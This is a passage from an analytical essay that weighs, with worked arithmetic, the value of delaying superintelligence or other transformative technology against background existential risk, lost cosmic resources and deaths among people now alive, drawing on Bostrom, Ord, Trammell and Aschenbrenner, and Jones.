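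A loss of 79 is nearly eighty years of the present world's value, but only about a millionth of the baseline's expected value of 80 million. The other three terms all contain W, so tiny changes in them can outweigh this loss. A background risk of one in a million a year would reduce expected value by 80 units, about as much as the later start does. A rise of one in a million in the chance of a good arrival would add 100 units, and an improvement of one part in a million in the future that follows would add 80 (own arithmetic), so either would offset the loss. The actual size of these changes is much harder to estimate.

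Ord similarly argues that if humanity could expect to last a million years, bringing progress forward by a year would be about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. For advancing progress to be the better option, the flow of value at the end would have to be far above the average for the rest of the future, or the lead gained would have to disappear while the flow was at a very high, brief peak.

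### The later start on a cosmic scale

A flow of 100 units a year may be far too low. If the technology eventually lets humanity settle other stars, a year at full scale could be enormously valuable. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that value from the number of people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, could support. He took it to have about 10^13 stars.

His higher estimate is for minds running on computers:

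1. A star surrounded by planet-sized computing machinery might perform 10^42 operations a second.
2. Multiplying by 10^13 stars gives 10^55 operations a second.
3. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations a second or fewer, so this would run about 10^38 minds at once.
4. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay costs 10^38 potential lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so Bostrom puts the loss at roughly 10^29 lives per second.

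The conservative estimate doesn't depend on digital minds. It assumes that about 10 billion biological humans live around each star, or 10^23 people in all. Dividing that total by the number of seconds in a century gives more than ten trillion (10^13) potential lives for each second of delay. Bostrom set aside a much larger estimate by Milan Cirkovic because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

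These figures describe the height of the curve, so they belong in c. Even on the conservative figure, the settled supercluster holds more than ten trillion times as many people as the Earth does now (own arithmetic). If value rises in proportion to population, today's flow is negligible next to the final flow. A pure delay would then do harm in expectation if the chance of a fixed end date exceeded about one in ten trillion. Anyone who rejects what Beckstead calls fanaticism will want better grounds than so small a chance for counting the delay as harmful.

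Bostrom's estimate relies on adding up lives, but he argues that the conclusion doesn't require utilitarianism. It also follows for people who value achievement, relationships or beauty, as long as they don't give one person's good less weight because many others exist, and they value later goods about as much as earlier ones.

Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the settled future produces f units of value a year for a billion years. One percentage point of the total is then 10 million times f, while each year of delay loses at most f. The reduction in risk therefore justifies at least 10 million years of delay, and more if galaxies last longer. Because f cancels, the result is the same whether each second of delay loses 10^13 lives or 10^29.

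The future in the running example is a thousand times shorter, so the same percentage-point gain offsets a shorter delay. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.81 adds a million units. At p = 0.81, each year of delay loses 81 units and adds 1, a net loss of 80. The gain therefore offsets 12,500 years of delay (own arithmetic).

Bostrom's exchange rate measures how small the loss from a later start is compared with the value of the whole future. It doesn't by itself justify waiting, because it leaves out the background risk during the wait. Over 10 million years, a yearly risk of one in a billion would add up to about 1% and cancel nearly all of the gain (own arithmetic).

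### Galaxies slipping out of reach

A later start leaves less of the universe within reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, there are galaxies that a spacecraft leaving today could never reach, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much of the universe humanity could ever reach and how fast that region is shrinking. The region still within reach, which Ord calls the affectable universe, is a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies.

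Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year, measured on a scale that removes the effect of expansion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the sphere loses three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume a year, or roughly one part in 5 billion. This comes to about three galaxies a year. For longer delays, the losses are:

| Delay in setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
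| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but our own group of 55 galaxies |

The percentages are much the same for any speed above 2% of the speed of light, though slower ships reach far fewer galaxies. Ord sees no need to rush. He says a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, what people achieved in each galaxy, or the speed of spacecraft by one part in 5 billion. For speed, a third of that improvement would be enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed (own arithmetic).

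Unlike the loss of the final year, this loss grows with the length of the future, because when a galaxy becomes unreachable, humanity loses everything that would ever have happened there. In the five-term account it belongs under ΔW. In the running example, which has a short future, it is one part in 5 billion of W, or 0.02 units, compared with 100 for the lost final year. If the future is a level plateau lasting 5 billion years, the two losses are equal. If the plateau lasts a trillion years, the lost galaxies matter 200 times as much as the lost final year (own arithmetic). Ord notes that the smallest stars should burn for trillions of years, so a future of that length is physically possible.

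The length of the future therefore doesn't affect how much a pure delay matters, but it does when part of the universe keeps changing regardless of the delay. The share at stake is still tiny, because losing 1% of the reachable galaxies takes about 50 million years. By this measure, reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies an even longer delay than Bostrom claimed.

Ord's figures rest on the standard model of cosmology, in which the force driving the expansion stays constant. Observations agree with that to within about 10%, but he stresses that the science isn't settled. If the expansion isn't accelerating, these limits might not apply. Other civilisations could also change the estimates. Bostrom confined his estimate to one supercluster partly because the larger the region, the greater the chance that others will have settled it first.

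### Unused resources: wasted or saved

Sunlight that escapes into space this year is gone for good, but most of the matter in the stars will still be there next year. Bostrom's 2003 paper opens with an image of suns lighting and heating empty rooms, which suggests that everything humanity doesn't use this year is lost, including the matter.

Ord estimates that stars will release less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Letting matter spiral into a black hole would turn 5.7% of its mass into light, if engineers could ever do it. The starlight that escapes before anyone arrives would then be a tiny part of the usable energy. The Sun loses about one part in 14 trillion of its mass as light each year, so a year of sunlight is about a trillionth of the energy the black-hole method could extract from it (own arithmetic).

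Whether the end date is fixed or moving depends largely on which resources the civilisation lives on. A civilisation living on starlight depends on a flow, and it loses a year for each year it starts late because the stars burn out at the same time whether or not it collects their light. A civilisation living on stored matter depends on a stock. If it starts a year late, it finds the stock almost intact and can last a year longer. In the running example, switching from the first kind of civilisation to the second moves the change in value caused by the delay from −79 to nearly +1. Bostrom's estimates of lives lost per second assume the first kind. For the second kind, a delay would only postpone most of those lives.

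The stock of matter only helps if there is time to use it. If an outside event ends the future while plenty of matter remains, time was the scarce resource, and the year lost to the delay is never made up.

There may even be an advantage in waiting to use resources. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the computer's temperature, and the universe is cooling. By Ord's figures, the background temperature in 500 billion years will be about a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computing. A civilisation that cared only about the total amount of computing would gather its resources, wait, and then work very slowly. Starting later would waste almost none of its energy.

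Ord treats this as an upper bound. Other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help, and no one knows how to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures. Distant galaxies would also keep moving out of reach during the wait, so even a civilisation that meant to leave everything untouched for half a trillion years would have to send its ships out early.

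## Danger in each year of waiting against danger at arrival

Most of the galaxies and nearly all their matter will still be there after a year's delay, but people have to survive the year to use them. The term −h·p·W in the five-term account covers the chance that they don't. Unless the yearly danger is very small, this term is much larger than the loss from starting late.

### What a delay adds and what it postpones

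Background risk is the yearly chance, before the technology arrives, of an existential catastrophe from other causes. Arrival risk is the one-off chance that the technology's arrival causes one. Other authors call these state risk and transition risk.

Bostrom compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about surgery. Without the operation, the patient has a small but growing risk of dying each day, while the operation carries a much larger risk all at once. A more skilful surgeon may be available next year, but the patient has to live that long. Bostrom applies the comparison to the lives of individuals. If it is applied to civilisation instead, the background risk does not include ordinary deaths from old age.

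An extra year adds to a danger that recurs every year but only postpones one that the world faces once. In the running example, the 20% chance of disaster on arrival comes a year later. Gan (2026) likewise argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that spreading the same gains in AI ability over more months adds months of danger from the systems already in use but doesn't change the danger of each advance.

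The added risk depends on which year the delay adds. If the delay affects all progress, the world spends another year at today's level of danger. If it affects only this technology, the extra year comes just before the technology's late arrival, when other inventions, such as the virus kit in the earlier example, may already be on sale. Bostrom expects background risk to rise as such technologies appear. Gan adds that AI models already in use are dangerous too, so halting at an advanced stage means waiting alongside more dangerous systems than halting early would.

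### The break-even improvement

If the background risk is 0.1% a year (h = 0.001), a year's delay reduces the expected value of the future by 0.001 × 0.8 × 10^8 = 80,000 units. This is about a thousand times the net loss of 79 units from a pure delay.

The delay can still be worthwhile if it improves the chance of a good arrival. The gain, Δp·W, has to exceed the loss, h·p·W. Since W appears on both sides, it cancels:

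**Δp > p·h**

In the example, the break-even improvement is 0.8 × 0.001, or 0.08 percentage points. The chance of a good arrival must rise from 80% to just above 80.08%, which removes 1/250 of the arrival risk. Including the 79 units lost to the later start raises the required improvement by only about a thousandth (own arithmetic).

Someone more pessimistic about the arrival needs a smaller improvement to justify waiting. If the chance of a good arrival is only 10%, the break-even improvement falls to 0.01 percentage points (own arithmetic), because most of the futures that a war during the wait would destroy would have ended at the arrival anyway.

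### If the danger continues afterwards

The loss is 80,000 units only if a good arrival makes later years much safer. A civilisation with a 0.1% risk of destruction every year would last about 1,000 years on average, not a million. If the risk stayed at that level after the arrival, W would be about 100,000 units, and the expected loss from a year of background risk would be only 0.001 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 80 units, which equals the value of one year at the higher level multiplied by the 80% chance of reaching it.

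The previous section found the same loss of 80 for a fixed end date. A constant yearly risk that nobody can change works like an end date that is fixed but unknown. In that case, subtracting both the risk term and a lost final year would count the same loss twice.

The next table keeps the background risk at 0.1% and varies the danger after a good arrival, assuming that nothing else ends the future (own arithmetic).

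| Yearly danger after a good arrival | Value of the future, W | Loss from one more year of background risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 80 |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 800 |
| 0.001% | 10 million | 8,000 |
| 0.0001% | 100 million | 80,000 |

The break-even improvement is about 0.08 percentage points in every row. A shorter future equally reduces the loss from a catastrophe during the wait and the gain from a safer arrival. Danger after arrival therefore affects how much is at stake more than it affects whether to wait.

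The time of perils hypothesis is the view that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect superintelligence to end such a period, since it could help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons. But the bottom row of the table applies only if the yearly danger falls a thousandfold and stays there. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert the hypothesis without defending it. Harris, in *Summary*, reports Thorstad's finding that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. This is because, as the table shows, preventing a catastrophe this year achieves little if another is likely soon.

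### When to stop waiting

The same comparison applies again after each year of delay. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder that uses it to find the best time to deploy superintelligence. If h is the background risk and r(t) the arrival risk at time t, the chance of surviving until launch and then succeeding is

e^(−ht) × (1 − r(t))

Waiting increases the chance of surviving both dangers as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − r, has a proportional growth rate above h, the yearly risk of waiting. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

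Suppose the arrival risk is r, safety work reduces it by 10% of its current level each year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Another year of waiting then removes 0.1 × r of arrival risk and adds 0.001 × (1 − r) of background risk. These are equal when r is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, at which point each is about 0.1 percentage points (own arithmetic).

The arrival risk would take about 30 years to fall to this level from the running example's 20%. The chance of surviving the wait and then succeeding would be about 96%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch. Slower safety progress can make the best wait longer, because the risk takes longer to fall. If it falls by 1% a year, the best time to launch is after about 79 years, when the arrival risk is 9%. But if it falls by less than 0.4% a year, immediate launch is best, because even the first year of waiting does more harm than good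 (own arithmetic).

If the background risk never falls below some positive level, waiting forever makes catastrophe certain, so a launch with any chance of success is better than never launching. This doesn't justify launching now, since the odds of success may still be improving quickly.

A government that fears a rival would launch sooner than is best for humanity as a whole. If it thinks the rival has a 1% chance of destroying it each year, and it counts its own destruction as total loss, it will accept a risk of about 9% at arrival (own calculation). A new safety technique that cuts the risk from 15% to 9% could lead it to launch a system it would otherwise have held back. Everyone else would face a 9% risk when they would have preferred to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

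In the model, success is all or nothing, and the value of the years spent waiting is left out. The equal-rates condition also compares the rates only at a single moment, but a year of slow progress may be worth waiting through if a breakthrough is likely to follow.

### Why faster progress might be safer

Binder takes the background risk as given. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model how the risk changes as technology advances. In their simplest model, the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. The chance of long-run survival is e^(−X), where X is the area under the curve of yearly danger over time.

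Progress takes the world through each level of technology once. The total danger is therefore the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels. With A for the technology level, A′ for its rate of growth and δ(A) for the danger at level A, this is

X = ∫ δ(A)/A′ dA

If the world moves through some range of levels twice as fast, it faces half as much total danger there, even if those levels are more dangerous than today's. The total falls even though the yearly danger rises sooner, which might lead people living through the acceleration to think that speed had made humanity less safe. A pure delay raises the total by adding one more year at today's danger, which is the term h in the five-term account.

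This argument is useful only if technology eventually becomes safe. If the danger added up over all future years is infinite, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress, though a permanent acceleration can sometimes make the total finite. Stopping progress for good also makes a catastrophe certain, because a danger that never goes away will eventually cause one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world sent back to 1924. The danger might be lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repeats one of them would probably end in disaster.

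They explain why danger might eventually fall by adding a government, or planner, that can buy safety. Consumption is the technology level A multiplied by x, the share of output that people keep for themselves. The rest goes on safety, including the income given up when the government bans a dangerous process. The yearly danger is

δ = k·A^α·x^β

where k sets the overall level of danger, α measures how strongly technology raises it, and β measures how strongly it responds to x. The authors assume that β is larger than α. A richer society could then keep consumption constant, spend all its further growth on safety, and become safer.

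A poor society spends nothing on safety in this model, because extra consumption is valuable to it and it has less of a future to protect. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety and the danger falls. When a harm rises and then falls as a society grows richer, economists call the pattern a Kuznets curve. Pollution, for example, may increase as a country industrialises and decrease once people can afford to clean it up.

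Survival is possible in the model only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. The rate of this fall, γ, has to be greater than 1, which means that consumption can raise wellbeing only up to some limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5. They start their simulation in 1949 and set today's danger at 0.1% a year, with the danger starting to decline about 25 years from now. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ahead ten years raises this chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so one year of pure delay would lower it by about 0.07 percentage points (own arithmetic).

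### What the argument for speed assumes

The argument holds only if every influence on danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the technologies that create danger speed up while safety tools and policies improve on their own schedule. Danger can then grow faster than protection, making the total danger over time infinite rather than finite and reducing the chance of survival to zero. They note that holding back tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research.

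Speed also affects the danger directly if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from living with old ones. Suppose the yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the time, so the total danger stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly danger and doubles the total. If ζ is less than 1, faster progress lowers the total. A series of experiments that each carry a fixed risk is an example of ζ equal to 1, so delaying them doesn't change the total danger unless some of them never take place.

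With good policy, faster progress reduces risk in a wider range of cases. Once a society is spending on safety, faster progress reduces the danger whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values (own arithmetic). This high limit depends partly on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

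The third assumption is that policy responds sensibly. The paper cites work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that governments are far from spending the right amount on existential risk. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. If so, wealth would do little to make them safer. This is a serious objection to the prediction that danger falls with wealth. It matters less to the simpler point about spending less time at each level, which doesn't require a planner but still needs some other reason to expect danger to fall.

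Another reader, responding to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, worried about a world where risk is low now but advanced AI will soon make it very high. In the simplest model, moving faster through the whole dangerous period would still help. The objection succeeds if people can use the low-risk years before that period to reduce the later danger. The simplest model omits this possibility, which belongs in Δp.

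Danger may also rise less steeply with wealth than assumed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries milder relationships, including one where danger rises with the logarithm of consumption. Under steady exponential growth, the yearly danger then increases by a constant amount each year instead of by a constant factor. The results still include sharp warnings about existential risk.

The 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, goes too far in taking this to mean that a pause only increases exposure to danger. The commentary itself quotes a passage in which the revised paper accepts that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate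 of experimentation. The 2024 version also states that the argument doesn't count against regulating the use of risky technologies. Neither version rules out delaying one dangerous technology while the rest of the economy advances.

### How large the background risk is

Natural risks are the easiest to estimate, because humanity has survived them for so long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to estimate that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Our ancestors would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long at the first rate, and about a 10% chance (own arithmetic) at the second. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a limit of 1 in 870,000.

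Survival could make the past look safer than it was, because nobody would be here to study a record that had ended in extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to affect their limits. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses a calculation that avoids the bias and finds that cosmic disasters happen less than about once in a billion years. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord puts all natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million a year.

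Man-made risks have no comparable record. Nuclear weapons are less than a century old, and engineered pandemics could become easier to cause. The estimates therefore rely mostly on judgement:

- Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their 0.1% a year from the Stern Review and do not estimate it themselves.
- Ord's 2020 book, as *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) recounts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. An interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, covers two of the parts: 10% from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics.
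- *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) arrives at about 0.2% a year from the doomsday argument. This treats each of us as a random member of everyone who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far, and if trillions more were still to come, it would be surprising to find ourselves so early in the sequence. The same paper cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 50%.

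Ord's total can't serve as h when AI is the technology in question. It includes the danger from AI, so using it would count the arrival risk twice. Leaving AI out reduces his estimate from about 0.18% to 0.07% a year. The doomsday argument and Rees's figure don't separate out AI at all. With p at 0.8, the break-even improvement changes as follows (own arithmetic, with century estimates spread evenly over the years):

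| Source of estimate | Background risk per year | Break-even improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, natural causes only | 0.0001% | 0.00008 |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, likely natural limit | 0.0011% | 0.0009 |
| Ord, engineered pandemics only | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| Ord, everything except AI | 0.07% | 0.06 |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| *Apocalypse Now?*, all causes | 0.2% | 0.16 |
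| Rees, all causes | 0.7% | 0.55 |

If natural causes were the only danger, the loss from starting later would matter about as much as the background risk, and the true break-even figure would be roughly double the one in the first row. For the estimates of man-made danger, the later start hardly matters.

These figures are rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that Ord meant his numbers to show orders of magnitude. Accuracy on nearer events hasn't settled whose judgement to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and forecasters with strong track records were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

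The risk in a given year can also differ greatly from the average over a century. If most of the danger comes from inventions expected in the 2080s, this year's background risk is well below the average. It could instead be above the average if dangerous AI systems already exist when a halt begins. Gan discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project to limit the existential risk from each leading company, for example to 1% a month. If a company's existing models posed that much risk throughout a one-year halt, the chance of catastrophe during the halt would be about 11%. The chance of a good arrival would then have to rise by about 10 percentage points to make the halt worthwhile, more than a hundred times the improvement needed at 0.1% a year (own arithmetic).

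## What the year costs people now alive

The background risk in the previous section left out ordinary deaths, because humanity as a whole survives them. On the person-affecting view, these deaths are most of the harm from a delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and some of them would have lived if the technology had come sooner.

### How many deaths a delay causes

Even an excellent drug has to go through trials, be manufactured, and reach patients all over the world. Bostrom gives these steps as reasons to doubt that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly lower the world's death rate. In his models, however, the death rate falls on the day superintelligence arrives.

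This lag affects who dies because of a delay more than it affects how many die. Suppose the technology arrives in 2030, the first treatments reach patients in 2035, and they spread steadily until everyone has them in 2045. If all of this happens a year later, nobody who dies in 2031 is worse off, because no treatment would have reached them anyway. But for most of the decade after 2035, a tenth of the world's people lack a treatment they would otherwise have had. Over the whole period, this adds up to a full year of preventable deaths (own arithmetic). The eighty-year-old with heart failure from the first section may die before the cure in either case, and the person who dies because of the delay is instead someone who is healthy today.

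Bostrom assumes a good arrival would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to about 1 in 1,400, so about 6 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would still die each year. That leaves 56 million deaths a year that the technology could postpone. With the running example's 80% chance of a good arrival, a one-year delay would lead to about 45 million more deaths in expectation (own arithmetic).

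The true figure would be lower if the treatments never reached poor countries, or if hospitals and regulators used the extra year to prepare for them. If the technology was going to kill everyone when it arrived, a delay would also give about eight billion people another year of life, a benefit the death toll leaves out.

### Now or never

In the simplest of Bostrom's models, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, he gives the average person another 40 years, roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (just over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

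(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Any risk below about 97% passes this test. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If the technology extends the remaining 40 years to only 60 and life is no better than before, the limit falls to 33%.

This test isn't enough to decide whether to wait a year, because the alternative to launching this year is usually launching next year. Suppose the risk is 90% now and will be 80% in a year. An immediate launch passes the test, but waiting would double the chance of a good arrival.

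### Choosing a date

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Let m₀ be a person's yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r(t) the arrival risk at time t. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − r(t))/m₁

years. The part before the plus sign is the expected years of life before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

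If safety work reduces the arrival risk at a steady rate s, life expectancy is greatest when people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19% (own arithmetic). From the running example's starting risk of 20%, the risk takes eight months to fall that far. The best wait in the previous section was about 30 years, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, because that calculation included only a 0.1% yearly chance of losing humanity.

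Bostrom gives these waiting times for other cases:

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the starting risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. If the work is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worth the deaths, and if it is very fast, most of it is done after a short wait. The published table appears to contain one error. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31 (own arithmetic).

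In these models, safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom later relaxes this assumption and finds that a short pause is often most useful once the system exists.

### The break-even improvement for one year

For a single year's delay, the improvement needed in the chance of a good arrival is approximately

**Δp > p·m₀ − m₁**

The term p·m₀ is the loss to people who would have benefited but die during the wait. The small correction m₁ is the value of the added year as a fraction of the 1,400 years a good arrival would bring. With p at 0.8 and m₀ at 2.5%, the chance of a good arrival has to rise from 80% to about 82% to offset the loss from deaths (own arithmetic).

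An annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by assuming that a person with 40 years left has the same chance of dying each year, but most people die in old age. The world's death rate is 62 million out of 8.2 billion, or about 0.75% a year. At this rate, the break-even improvement is about 0.5 percentage points.

| Chance of loss during the year | Yearly rate | Break-even improvement, in percentage points |
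|---|---|---|
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| A person dies, at the actual world rate | 0.75% | 0.5 |
| A person dies, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 2.0 |

The gap between the two views comes almost entirely from these rates, since a person is much more likely than humanity to die during the wait. Catastrophes can also kill people, and adding the 0.1% background risk to the actual death rate raises the person-affecting figure to about 0.6 (own arithmetic). The length of life after a good arrival barely affects this figure, for the same reason that the length of humanity's future canceled out of the impersonal one.

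The best launch date also depends heavily on the death rate used. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, lowering the annual death rate from 2.5% to 0.75% extends the best wait from eight months to about eleven years, by which time the risk has fallen to 6% (own arithmetic). The best wait would actually be somewhat shorter, because people alive today would age in the meantime and their death rate would rise. Even so, the case for launching within months in this example depends on a simplification about when people die.

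Ordinary medical progress would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does today, so it might make sense to postpone the launch for decades. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away.

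### Impatience and better lives

Discounting usually makes an early launch less attractive in Bostrom's models because most of the benefit is extra centuries of life in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and the 40 years people can expect now count as about 18. The acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice therefore falls from 97% to 44% (own arithmetic).

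If life after the launch is also much better than life now, a higher discount rate can instead favour an earlier launch, because each year of waiting postpones the improvement. Suppose life becomes twice as good, the starting risk is 50%, and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. According to Bostrom, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% then shortens the best waiting time from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

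The break-even improvement for one year changes as follows, again with an 80% chance of a good arrival (own arithmetic, in percentage points):

| Assumptions | Death rate 2.5% | Death rate 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life equally good | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3% discounting, life equally good | 1.4 | None |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 2.9 | 1.5 |

"None" means that the delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't make the technology's arrival any safer. At the actual death rate, someone who discounts the future at 3% and expects the technology to make life longer but not better would rather have one more safe year before taking a 20% risk of death.

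However good life becomes after the launch, waiting is still worthwhile if the chance of reaching that life grows faster than deaths and discounting reduce its value. With Bostrom's death rate, 3% discounting and 10% safety progress a year, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 34% (own arithmetic).

### Diminishing returns

Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Bostrom takes this to mean that most people would value ten more years less if they already expected to live for centuries than if they expected to live for decades. Using estimates from health economics, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, after adjusting for discounting and quality.

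This makes the model's best wait somewhat longer. With 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch and 10% safety progress a year, the best wait rises from zero to 1.1 years if the starting risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years if it is 50%. But in Bostrom's figures, the risk at launch is still 18% in the first case and 21% in the second.

Diminishing returns matter much more if the technology makes people richer without making them live longer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone (recalled in Jones 2025, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*). Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

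A simple calculation shows why. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at $10 million, or about 180 times a year's consumption. Over 40 years, this makes each year of life worth about 4.5 times what the person consumes in it. Let γ again measure how fast extra consumption loses value, with a ceiling on wellbeing whenever it is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The largest one-off risk of death worth taking for greater wealth, with no change in length of life, is then as follows (own arithmetic, without discounting):

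| γ | Ten times richer | A hundred times richer | Unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 51% | 100% |
| 2 | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Jones uses a γ of 2 in his 2025 paper. At that value, no amount of wealth would justify the running example's 20% arrival risk, so people now alive would do better never to launch a technology that only made them richer.

Jones also found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. A rich person gains little from more money but a great deal from another year of life. If people live for 1,400 years and have unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk rises from 18% to about 98%, even with γ at 2 (own arithmetic). The case for accepting high risks on behalf of the living therefore depends mainly on whether the technology would greatly extend their lives.

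### Who gains from an early arrival

Averages hide large differences between people. In the running example, without discounting, a healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the technology is supposed to give everyone, so they gain slightly from a year's delay even if the arrival becomes no safer. For someone with a 5% chance of dying during the year to break even, the risk of a fatal arrival must fall by about 4 percentage points. Someone with more than a 20% chance of dying loses by waiting even if the extra year makes the arrival perfectly safe, because death during the wait is more likely than a fatal arrival would have been (own arithmetic).

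Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Many theories of social welfare give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, a view called prioritarianism. He argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the worse off have less to lose and many of them can't wait. He says that people in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

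The argument depends partly on who counts as badly off. An old person has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom doubts that the years already lived should count against anyone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. Their claims are equal if total length of life is what matters.

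Another view is that a full life lasts about seventy years and living much longer adds little. This would favour a significantly later launch, because the young would have a normal lifespan to lose and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom suspects that people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that they valued staying alive, though not that they would want to live for centuries.

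The prioritarian argument also assumes that the worse off would receive the treatments in time. If the treatments took ten years to reach poor countries, many sick people there would die before receiving them, while everyone there would face the arrival risk immediately. Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would share in the benefits.

### What living people care about

Many people would give up years of their own lives for their children, and many want humanity to continue after they are gone. Haggstrom objects that the models count people's wellbeing but leave out most of their preferences, including his own concern for future generations. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000.

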